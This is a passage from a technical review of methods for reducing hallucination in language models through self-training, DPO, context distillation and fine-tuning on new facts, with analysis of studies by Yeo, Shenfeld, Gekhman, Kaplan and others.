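On biographies, the reference-free labels gave almost as high a percentage of correct claims as the reference-based ones. Part of this gain came from shorter texts, since both models also made fewer correct claims than before. The reference-free labels helped less on medical questions, where Llama 1 made slightly more errors than after SFT. The reference-based labels gave a higher percentage correct in all four comparisons and never reduced the number of correct claims.

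Tian and colleagues' best-known figures are for reference-based labels, which cut error rates by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions. Reference-free labels cut them by about 39% and 19%. All these reductions are measured against Llama-2-chat, Meta's chatbot version of the model, rather than against the SFT version.

The same scorer produced the reference-based labels and evaluated these results, which probably favours those labels. But human raters confirmed a large gain for Llama 1 with those labels, from 58.2% to 84.6% correct on biographies. The confidence samples came from Llama 1 even when the researchers trained Llama 2, so the Llama 2 results do not show a model learning from its own confidence.

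Confidence may have worked better here than in Yeo's ablation because the texts are long, though the two studies measure success differently. A biography can leave out a doubtful claim, but an answer to a question about a date has to include the date, which a confidence score cannot supply if the model doesn't know it.

### A teacher with the text in its prompt

Yeo's chosen and rejected answers come from one model with two different prompts. Researchers had used that difference for training before. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) traces the idea to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021, who trained a model without a prompt to match the output probabilities of a model with one. This is context distillation, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher's advantage is what it can read. (Other self-distillation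 uses an earlier frozen copy with no extra text, as in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).)

Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student more information than a written answer does. If the teacher gives 1931 a probability of 95%, the student learns that probability and those of all the other tokens, whereas a preference pair records only that 1931 was preferred to 1928.

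In *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025), the student stores what it learns about a document in a small add-on module. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) trains the student without questions. A frozen copy of the model reads the start of a document, and the student learns to match the copy's predictions for the rest without seeing the start.

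Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, made two changes to this design. Their teacher sees a worked answer as well as the source text, and the student learns from text that it writes itself, which researchers call on-policy training. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), repeats these steps:

1. The student answers a question without any supporting text.
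2. The teacher receives the same question along with the source text and a worked answer, and computes its own probabilities at each position in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.
4. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's.

The last step updates the teacher. A permanently frozen teacher gave stable but worse results, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

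Shenfeld and colleagues tested SDFT on facts that the model could not already know. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the training data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended, and used GPT-5 to write questions and answers about them. Before this training, the model answered none correctly. When every detail had to be right, it scored 80% after ordinary SFT on GPT-5's answers and 89% after SDFT. A model with the right article in its prompt scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025, SFT again scored 80% and SDFT scored 98%.

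These results are much stronger than Yeo's, but they depend on answers from GPT-5. When the teacher was given only the article, as Yeo's model is, strict accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, below the 80% from SFT on GPT-5's answers. The article alone was a better context than the answer alone, but the teacher needed both. The test covers one model and a small set of articles, but it suggests that a good answer from a stronger model can help more than a sophisticated way of learning from the model's own answers.

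Larger models may need less of this help. On science questions, where the teacher sees a worked solution, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to larger models making better use of their prompts. In Yeo's experiment, by contrast, the 1.1-billion-parameter model gained most, perhaps because finding a fact in a short passage is easier than learning from a worked solution.

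*GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) stays closer to Yeo's design because its teacher sees no worked answer. The model solves each mathematics problem eight times with the source document in view, and the problem is used for training only if at least four solutions reach the same answer. The student then learns to reproduce the full solutions that reached that answer. This gate serves the same purpose as Yeo's S_L, but *GATES* has no equivalent of S_K, so the student also trains on problems it can already solve.

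On 50 held-out problems, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% with the gate and to 54% without it. That is a difference of only four problems, but the gate also helped on public mathematics tests, where the average was 35.4% with it and 31.1% without it. Some of the overall gain may come from formatting, since the trained model more often finished with an answer that the grading program could read. Stein and colleagues also warn that solutions may agree because they all contain the same error, a weakness that S_L shares.

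### Whose text the student learns from

Shenfeld and colleagues credit on-policy training with much of SDFT's success. In a test on choosing software tools, on-policy training beat training on answers written by the same teacher. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) found the opposite when models learned facts from documents, and traced the result to two causes.

One is the measure of distance between student (S) and teacher (T). Two versions of a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, are in use:

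forward: Σ T(a) log[T(a)/S(a)]

reverse: Σ S(a) log[S(a)/T(a)]

Both sums run over the possible next tokens a and are zero when the two models agree, but they differ greatly in how strongly they correct a student that gives the right token a low probability. Suppose each year is one token, and the student gives 1931 a probability of 0.1% and 1928 the other 99.9%, while the teacher gives them 95% and 5%. The forward version pushes up the student's raw score for 1931 with a strength of about 0.95. The reverse version pushes with a strength of only about 0.01, because it multiplies the push by the student's probability for the token.

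The other cause is that a student model that starts an answer wrongly gets no practice in finishing it correctly. If the right code is ABCD and the student begins with X, all later corrections apply to a text that begins with X. Cho and colleagues showed this with random codes that the model could only have learned from the document. With the forward measure, students trained on the correct text learned codes of every length tested, while students trained on their own text failed once the codes exceeded a few dozen tokens.

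The pattern held for questions about real scientific papers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.148 without training and 0.764 with the paper in its prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. Without the paper, it scored 0.390 after on-policy training with the reverse measure, 0.485 after plain SFT on answers the teacher wrote, and 0.558 after training with Cho and colleagues' own method, which relies on the teacher only where the two models disagree strongly. The SFT version is close to Yeo's procedure without the rejected answers, and it improved the score by a little over half as much as putting the paper in the prompt did.

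SDFT is less of an exception than it looks, because Shenfeld and colleagues present it with the reverse measure but report that the forward one, which avoids the first problem, worked best in practice. *GATES* also got most of its gain from training the student to imitate the teacher's text. Yeo's choice to train on an answer written with the passage in view is therefore fairly well supported for facts the student does not know.

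When a teacher model has extra text, its student can pick up habits that make no sense without that text. Some of the student models trained by Shenfeld and colleagues began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly removed these phrases. Yeo addresses the same problem earlier, by instructing the model in the prompt not to mention the document.

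The loss of hesitation is harder to fix. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that training that strongly suppresses a model's expressions of uncertainty can damage its reasoning, even when all the training examples are correct. *Steering the Teacher* (2026) adjusts the teacher's probabilities partly so that students keep reconsidering their own steps. The same concern applies to Yeo's labels, although neither paper studies the recall of encyclopedic facts. A model that has just read the answer is unlikely to hedge, and the student learns to copy its confident wording whether or not it has learned the fact.

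## Training on the selected pairs and what it achieved

In the last stage, each model trains on its chosen and rejected answers with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses that model's scores to train the language model. DPO skips the separate model and adjusts the language model's probabilities directly.

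### The DPO loss

Take a question x with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The loss compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy of the SFT model, π_ref, which is also where the training starts:

δ_c = log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)]

δ_r = log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

loss = −log σ(β(δ_c − δ_r)), averaged over all pairs

The first quantity, δ_c, measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since the start of DPO, and δ_r measures the same for the rejected answer. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the gap between them into a number between 0 and 1. At the start, both quantities are zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair. If the chosen answer then becomes 2.7 times as probable and the rejected answer 2.7 times less probable, the gap grows to about 2, and with β = 0.3 the loss falls to about 0.44.

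Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, both with weight β·σ(β(δ_r − δ_c)). The σ factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as δ_c − δ_r grows, so pairs the model has already learned to separate have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The constant β sets how soon the push fades. At β = 0.3, the σ part drops to 0.1 once the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of about 1,500. At β = 0.1, the same drop requires a factor of about 3.5 billion. A higher β therefore keeps the model closer to its SFT version.

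This formula does not take truth into account. At the start of training, a pair gets the same weight whether its rejected answer is false or correct, so only the selection of pairs can protect correct answers.

### When both answers are acceptable

The logistic function σ comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which each answer has a hidden quality score. In this model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference in their scores. If two answers are equally good, people should prefer each about half the time. Over many such judgements, training updates in opposite directions cancel out, and the difference in scores stays near zero.

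Yeo and colleagues always treat the answer written with the passage in view as the preferred one, without judging either answer, so the pushes never cancel. If both answers correctly give 1931 as the year the observatory opened, half of every update still works against a correct answer. The model can learn only the other differences between the two, such as wording or length.

Training can also make the chosen answer less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap. Suppose two answers each start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41, even though both answers are now less likely. The 14.5 percentage points they lost have gone to other answers, and the loss does not control which ones.

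*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell after DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to other answers, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

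In their analysis, the chosen answer tends to lose more probability when the model's internal representations of the two answers are more alike. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests a related cause. A single training step on one pair also raised the probability of paraphrases of the chosen answer. If decreases also spread to answers with similar meanings, lowering the probability of a correct rejected answer could lower that of the chosen one too.

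These findings support the decision to discard questions the model already answers well. Razin and colleagues also found that removing the most similar pairs prevented the damage to refusals better than the usual remedy of adding an SFT term to the loss. But they measured similarity using the model's internal representations, and simpler measures based on shared words did not identify the harmful pairs. A contradiction score measures neither kind of similarity. "The observatory opened in 1931" and "The observatory opened in 1928" contradict each other almost completely, yet their wording is nearly identical. The filter keeps such a pair, but DPO may still cause displacement on it. Yeo and colleagues compare the trained models' answers but do not report what happened to the probabilities of the chosen answers, so it is unclear how much displacement occurred.

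### The experiment

Yeo and colleagues trained TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. They set β to 0.3, used 32 pairs per training step and stopped every DPO run after 300 steps. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was a twentieth of the rate in the SFT stage.

The researchers' main test, Wiki-Test, used ten new Wikipedia articles from each of the ten topics. GPT-4 wrote two questions per article, 200 in all, and the researchers checked by hand that the questions matched the articles. Each trained model and its SFT version then answered the questions without seeing the article. GPT-4 compared the two answers against the article twice, and split verdicts counted as ties.

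This design compares answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. A win means that GPT-4 found one answer more truthful, but the winning answer may still contain errors, and a tie may mean that both answers were wrong. The published win rate for the 7-billion-parameter model, 40.4%, would be 80.8 wins out of 200 questions, so either the number of questions or the way of counting must have differed from the description.

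The researchers compared filtered training, with both thresholds at 0.5, against three alternatives:

- **Unfiltered training** used all 5,780 pairs. The rejected answer was still the most contradictory of the ten, so only the selection of questions changed.
- **GPT-3.5 labels** replaced the chosen answers with ones that GPT-3.5 wrote from memory, again without filtering.
- **DoLa** involves no training. It is a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of different layers of the model in order to favour factual tokens.

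DoLa produced only marginal gains, and only for the two larger models. Self-training worked better for TinyLlama than training on GPT-3.5's labels. With GPT-3.5's labels, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models won and lost more often and tied less often, so these labels may have changed their answers more. Yeo and colleagues suspect that errors in GPT-3.5's knowledge caused the extra losses.

The comparison between self-written labels and a stronger model's labels was uneven because the smaller model saw the passage and GPT-3.5 did not. The filtering also differed. Isolating the value of self-written labels would have required giving GPT-3.5 the same passages and the same selection of questions. GPT-3.5 had already used the passages to write a third of the SFT answers, so the extra cost would have been moderate.

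### Filtered against unfiltered training

Training on the pairs filtered at 0.5 beat training on the full set for the two smaller models, but not for the 13-billion-parameter one. That exception fits poorly with the argument about acceptable answers. The filter classed more questions as known for the largest model than for either smaller one, and discarded 61% of the largest model's pairs in all. If those pairs were mostly harmful, removing them should have helped this model most.

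Chance may explain some of this. A win rate of 40% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two training methods is weak evidence that one is better. Chance is much less likely to explain the overall advantage over the SFT models. The 7-billion-parameter model's margin of 30.5 points, for example, has a standard error of about 4.5.

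A second test gives better support for filtering. Yeo and colleagues drew 200 random questions from those the filter had classed as known and measured how often each trained model lost to its SFT version. The models trained with filtering lost less often than those trained without it, even though the unfiltered models had trained on these questions, with every chosen answer based on the source passage. This would be expected if DPO damages correct answers when both answers in a pair are acceptable. Scores on general benchmarks followed the same pattern.

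The known-item results include only losses, though, so they don't show whether unfiltered training made the answers worse overall or merely changed more of them. Suppose one model changes 10% of its answers and another changes 30%, with half of each model's changes better and half worse. The second model would lose three times as often as the first, but it would also win three times as often. Win rates on the same questions would show whether this happened.

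### Higher thresholds and repeated passes

The win rate generally rose as the threshold for S_K increased from 0.5 to 0.8. It rose most for the 13-billion-parameter model, which narrowed its gap to unfiltered training, and least for TinyLlama.

Yeo and colleagues suggest that, besides removing false alarms, a higher threshold picks out the questions on which the SFT model really fails, where training can help most.

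Both explanations are based on the selection of pairs, but the number of times the model saw each pair also changed. Every run had 300 steps of 32 pairs, or 9,600 presentations, so the model saw each pair more often when the set was smaller. The table gives the number of pairs at each threshold and the resulting number of passes over the set.

| Threshold for S_K | 1.1B: pairs | 1.1B: passes | 7B: pairs | 7B: passes | 13B: pairs | 13B: passes |
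|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filtering | 5,780 | 1.7 | 5,780 | 1.7 | 5,780 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 4,172 | 2.3 | 2,379 | 4.0 | 2,234 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 3,459 | 2.8 | 1,834 | 5.2 | 1,708 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 2,742 | 3.5 | 1,401 | 6.9 | 1,277 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 2,035 | 4.7 | 1,053 | 9.1 | 946 | 10.1 |

At the highest threshold, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on each pair about ten times, six times as often as in unfiltered training. Its win rate also rose most steeply, while TinyLlama, with the fewest repetitions, had the weakest rise. The models rank in the same order by rise in win rate as by number of passes, so repetition could account for part of the improvement.

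Yeo and colleagues noticed the extra passes but treated them as a risk. They were surprised that the models did not overfit (learn the training pairs so closely that they did worse on new questions). They did not test whether the repetition helped.

Two extra runs would separate the explanations. One would train the largest model for 300 steps on 946 pairs drawn at random from the full set, which would keep the repetition but remove the selection. The other would train it on the 946 selected pairs for only about 49 steps, so that it saw each pair 1.7 times, as in the unfiltered run. If the random pairs worked as well as the selected ones, the knowledge detector would be adding little to the result at that threshold.

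Another weakness of the threshold study is that it used the same 200 questions as the main comparison. Picking the best threshold from its results therefore means tuning the method on its own test questions, and some of the apparent advantage of a high threshold could be luck with those questions. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of questions would avoid this.

### What the models can have learned

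The test questions came from articles that the models had not trained on. Learning from a training pair that "Shameika" was the lead single from Fiona Apple's album does not directly help a model answer a question about a different musician. Related articles may share a few facts, but most of the gain must come from something that carries over between questions.

Some of DPO's gains may come from repairing the SFT model. Every comparison uses that model as its baseline, and it had been trained partly on its own errors. If this training made it worse at answering, DPO could win many comparisons by undoing the damage. No comparison includes the original pretrained model, which could have answered with a few examples in its prompt, or a model given plain SFT on the grounded answers. The second would be especially useful because it would show whether the rejected answers, and therefore DPO, add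 anything.

The training may also help a model use facts it already has. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues observe that models hallucinate even when they hold the relevant knowledge, and use a model's evaluations of its own answers to train it towards factual ones. Llama 2 had probably seen much of Wikipedia in pretraining, and Yeo and colleagues acknowledge such prior exposure for their material in general. A model that learned to give the answer it had most support for, instead of elaborating freely, might do better on articles outside the DPO set.

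The simplest possibility is that the models learned to claim less, as the Fiona Apple pair suggested. If each claim in an answer independently has an 80% chance of being true, an answer with one claim is entirely true 80% of the time, but an answer with four claims only 41% of the time. A model that stopped adding details would therefore look more truthful without knowing anything new. GPT-4 compared the answers for truthfulness, not for how much they told the reader, so leaving out details carried no obvious penalty.

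Yeo and colleagues do not report how long the answers are or how many claims they make, and they describe no control for either. The two pairs they print suggest that this matters. In the Fiona Apple pair, which the filter kept, the chosen answer has 26 words and the rejected one nearly 60. In the Will Smith pair, which the filter discarded, the chosen answer is slightly longer, with 62 words against 53. Two pairs are weak evidence, but a wider pattern is plausible because longer answers make more claims, and each claim could contradict the passage. Both the filter and the rule for picking the rejected answer may therefore make long, detailed answers more likely to be the ones the model is trained against. A higher threshold would strengthen that tendency, and more passes would reinforce its effect on the model.

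Labels written without the passage worked much less well, which shows that grounded answers are better training material. But answers written from a passage may differ in style as well as accuracy, since a model given the relevant sentence is probably less likely to pad its answer with other material. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the benefit comes from accuracy alone.

Shorter answers with fewer false details would still be better for the reader, but if an instruction to answer in one sentence worked as well, the knowledge detector, the 5,780 questions and the round of DPO would be unnecessary. This would be easy to test by giving the SFT model that instruction on the same 200 questions. Counting correct and incorrect claims separately, as Tian and colleagues did for their biographies, would show whether training increased the number of correct claims or only reduced the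 number of incorrect ones.

Yeo and colleagues tested the model on questions from new articles and on questions it already knew, but they report no results for the questions that the detector flagged and the model then trained on. New knowledge would show most clearly on those questions. Asking them again in different words, without the passage, would show how many the model had learned to answer.

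## Whether learning unknown facts causes new hallucinations

Teaching a model facts that it lacks may cause hallucinations. If SFT rewards a model for stating things it has no basis for, the model may learn to do so in general. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who had suggested this, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* One of their remedies is to remove unknown facts from the training data, the reverse of what Yeo's filter does. They report that Meta applied the finding to Llama 3 by keeping its instruction-training examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

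### The SliCK categories

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, and short factual questions such as where a person was born. To measure how well the model knew each answer, they prompted it with ten different sets of four worked examples of the same kind of question, one set at a time. For each set, the model gave one greedy answer and 16 sampled at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

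The resulting scheme, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), has four categories:

| Category | Ten greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | not used | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | not used | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
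| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The first three categories together make up "Known", so one correct answer in 170 keeps a fact out of the Unknown category. Unlike the detectors in the founding studies, SliCK measures correctness rather than agreement, so a fact counts as Unknown even if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Exact matching makes some mistakes. Of 100 non-matching answers checked, 90 were wrong, and the rest were paraphrases of the reference or were broader or narrower than it. Still, no model in the main comparison answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after training, which suggests that the category mostly contains facts the model cannot produce.

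### What happened as the model learned new facts

Every training set contained 6,142 questions, and only the mix of categories changed. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so answering them required knowledge the model had before training. Gekhman and colleagues counted it as a hallucination with respect to the model's existing knowledge if the model could answer a question before training but not afterwards. This definition covers both facts that training erased and facts that the model still stores but no longer retrieves.

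The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten passes over the training data, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. When training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples hardly changed the test results. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every training answer, and models trained on sets with Unknown examples scored lower than models trained on the same sets without them. Training for 50 passes on only Known examples lowered test results only slightly, so long training alone does not explain the difference.

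A linear regression over all the runs summarizes the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

Accuracy is in percent, and the formula accounts for 86% of the variation (R² = 0.86). If half the training set is Unknown, the formula predicts that learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the run with this mix, accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

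Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time. The table shows its percentage accuracy on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones. The last row is for training on the natural mix of categories.

| Training questions | All: early stop | All: 50 passes | HighlyKnown: early stop | HighlyKnown: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
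| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes over Unknown facts, the model failed on 44% of the test questions it had always answered correctly before. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best results, better even than training on HighlyKnown ones, mainly because it improved accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions. This suggests that training works best on facts the model recalls unreliably, which supports part of the case for self-training.

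Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that did not appear in training, but by at most 6 points, compared with as much as 14 on the kinds that did. The regression coefficients were also smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis.

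They tested one model, with short answers, and left DPO for future work. But they cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) that is closer to Yeo's labels. Lin's group fine-tuned one version of a model on text that a pretrained model wrote unaided, and another on text that it wrote with retrieved documents. The second version was less factual, possibly because the documents introduced new facts. If the same holds for Yeo's chosen answers, what makes them more accurate could also make them riskier to train on.

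### Old facts can go before new ones arrive

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the process from the start of pretraining in much smaller models, with about 44 million parameters by default. They trained these models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. None of these facts could be worked out from the others.

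At first, a model could learn only how common each birthplace was. When asked about someone who wasn't in its training data, it gave each birthplace a probability that matched how common it was, which is the best a model can do without the fact. As it began to learn about individuals, it also started making confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in the training data, though it was less confident about them than about people who were.

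Zucchet and colleagues then trained the models on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, while the models had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made this worse. Mixing biographies of the original people into the training data, a technique called replay, reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial collapse.

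Early stopping would not have helped here, because the model lost old facts before it learned new ones. In Gekhman's experiment, most of the damage came later, as the model learned the Unknown examples. The studies differ in model size, data and training, and it is unclear which of these explains the difference in timing. A short self-training run could therefore still damage what the model already knows.

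A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store much of the model's factual knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention patterns stayed stable during the collapse, and that a toy network without attention layers behaved in much the same way. This suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, where learning new associations seems to corrupt old ones.

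### Similar names interfere with one another

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues returned to the question with newer open models. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested on other HighlyKnown questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, learned the question format in one or two passes and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out questions, but its accuracy fell to 78% as it learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown questions in training, it ended at 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern and ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained without Unknown facts.

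Accuracy fell more on facts that the model only partly knew. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, the smallest model dropped from about 64% to 43%. Self-training could most easily strengthen the model's knowledge of these facts, but if the question set misses some of them, the model is especially likely to get those wrong after learning something new.

Avoiding unknown facts can also reduce accuracy. When the model trained only on HighlyKnown questions, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones fell from roughly 16% to 4–5%, lower than after training that included Unknown facts. Training on easily recalled facts may make it harder for the model to recall those it knows less well.

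Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. If the model learns a habit of answering without a basis, any unknown facts should cause forgetting. If the model runs out of capacity, the number of new facts should matter, whatever they are about. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the damage should depend on how similar the new facts are to the old.

To separate these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After a million new facts, its score on held-out questions about real places had dropped by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, but by only about 4 when they had codes.

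The damage also shrank gradually as the entries became less name-like. With 10,000 facts, the name-like entries lowered the score by 10.3 points. Replacing one piece of each name with a piece of code reduced the drop to 7.2 points, replacing two reduced it to 3.8, and using fully random codes reduced it to 2.1. Before any of this training, the model's internal representations of the more name-like groups were also closer to those of real cities. Inventing the countries as well made almost no difference, so the damage came from the places' similarity to real ones.

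This is strong evidence against a simple shortage of room. It also counts against the habit explanation, since the model knew no more about the codes than about the names. However, a model might learn to answer freely only about things that look like codes, which would not affect its answers about Milan. Gekhman's finding that damage spreads to other kinds of question could fit either a habit or interference between similar subjects.

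### A simple model of the interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the network as an associative memory. Inside the network, a vector k, called a key, represents each subject, and another vector u represents each possible answer. Storing a fact links the two. When training adds a new fact with answer a, the score of any answer y for an old subject changes by approximately

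Δscore(y) = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities. The angle brackets are inner products, which are large when two vectors point in similar directions. The first bracket measures how strongly the new fact favours answer y, and the second measures how much the two subjects overlap.

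Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. The score for "Greece" rises for Milan too, because the two names have similar keys. If that score overtakes the score for "Italy", the model will answer that Milan is in Greece. A random code in place of the name Bergadena has a key that overlaps less with Milan's, so learning that the code belongs to Greece has little effect on Milan.

When a model learns many new facts, the risk of forgetting an old one rises with the learning rate and the sum of the squared overlaps, and falls as the old answer's lead over its nearest competitor grows. Half-known facts presumably have a small lead, which would explain why forgetting affected them most.

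The formula predicts the order of the effects better than their size. In the model's last layer, the average similarity to real cities was 0.71 for the name-like entries and 0.45 for the codes, on a scale where 1 is identical. If these were the overlaps in the formula, the squared overlap per fact could differ by at most a factor of about five. A million codes should then have done more damage than 10,000 names, but they did less, possibly because all keys share a component that raises the measured similarity without causing interference. Kaplan and colleagues claim only to predict the order, and their derivation assumes fixed keys, although their measurements show that the representations shift during training.

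### Learning new facts while keeping the old ones

They tested two ways to reduce the damage. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in percent, on the Unknown facts it trained on and on the held-out known facts.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| all layers | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
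| all layers, with self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| all layers, no Unknown facts in training | – | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. That suits a developer who wants to change only the format or style of the answers, but it defeats the purpose of teaching missing facts. (The paper's appendix is inconsistent here. One passage states that training all the attention layers is not enough, but the figures show that it worked as well as training any single part of them.)

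Self-distillation keeps most of both. The version in this study has three steps:

1. The model trains for one pass on HighlyKnown questions, to learn the format.
2. The researchers freeze a copy of it as the teacher.
3. The model continues training on Known and Unknown questions together, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the teacher's.

The loss in the third step is

loss = (loss on the training answers) + λ × (forward Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher to the student)

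with λ = 1. This teacher serves only as a record of how the model behaved before it learned the new facts. Held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

A copy taken before any training gave the worst results, probably because it held the model back from learning the format. Later copies protected old facts less well because they had already begun to drift.

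Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens did nothing. This suggests that the relative probability of plausible answers is what needs protecting. Four methods that restrict the weights instead, including a penalty for moving them away from their earlier values, reached only 80–83% on held-out facts.

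Ordinary training data gave a similar but smaller effect. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses in which new facts appear only incidentally. Standard SFT ended 7.4 points below the highest held-out accuracy that any run reached, while self-distillation ended 1.7 points below it. Compared with the model before training, standard SFT lost 2.6 points and self-distillation gained 3.1. The test had only 229 questions, so these last two differences are about six and seven answers, respectively.

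### Whether this contradicts Yeo's result

Yeo's filtered models beat their SFT versions on new questions, and lost to those versions on known questions less often than the unfiltered models did. By Gekhman's account, however, the filter should do harm. Several differences between the studies could explain this conflict, but these explanations are inferences, because no study here applied SliCK to Yeo's questions or compared SFT and DPO on the same facts.

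A known example reinforces a correct answer in SFT, while in DPO the rejected answer is often correct too. Gekhman could therefore be right to keep known examples for SFT, and Yeo could be right to remove them for DPO.

The two groups also mean different things by "unknown". With an S_K just above 0.5, the model may still answer correctly in up to four of ten attempts, and Gekhman would call such a fact MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown. Even ten wrong answers would not be enough to make a fact Unknown in SliCK. If a model is right 5% of the time, ten samples miss the correct answer about 60% of the time, but 160 samples miss it only about 0.03% of the time. This calculation shows only the effect of taking more samples, since the studies also use different prompts and temperatures. Yeo's selected questions are therefore probably a mixture of partly known and missing facts. In Gekhman's experiment,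 the natural mixture did as well at early stopping as MaybeKnown facts alone, even though over a third of it was Unknown.

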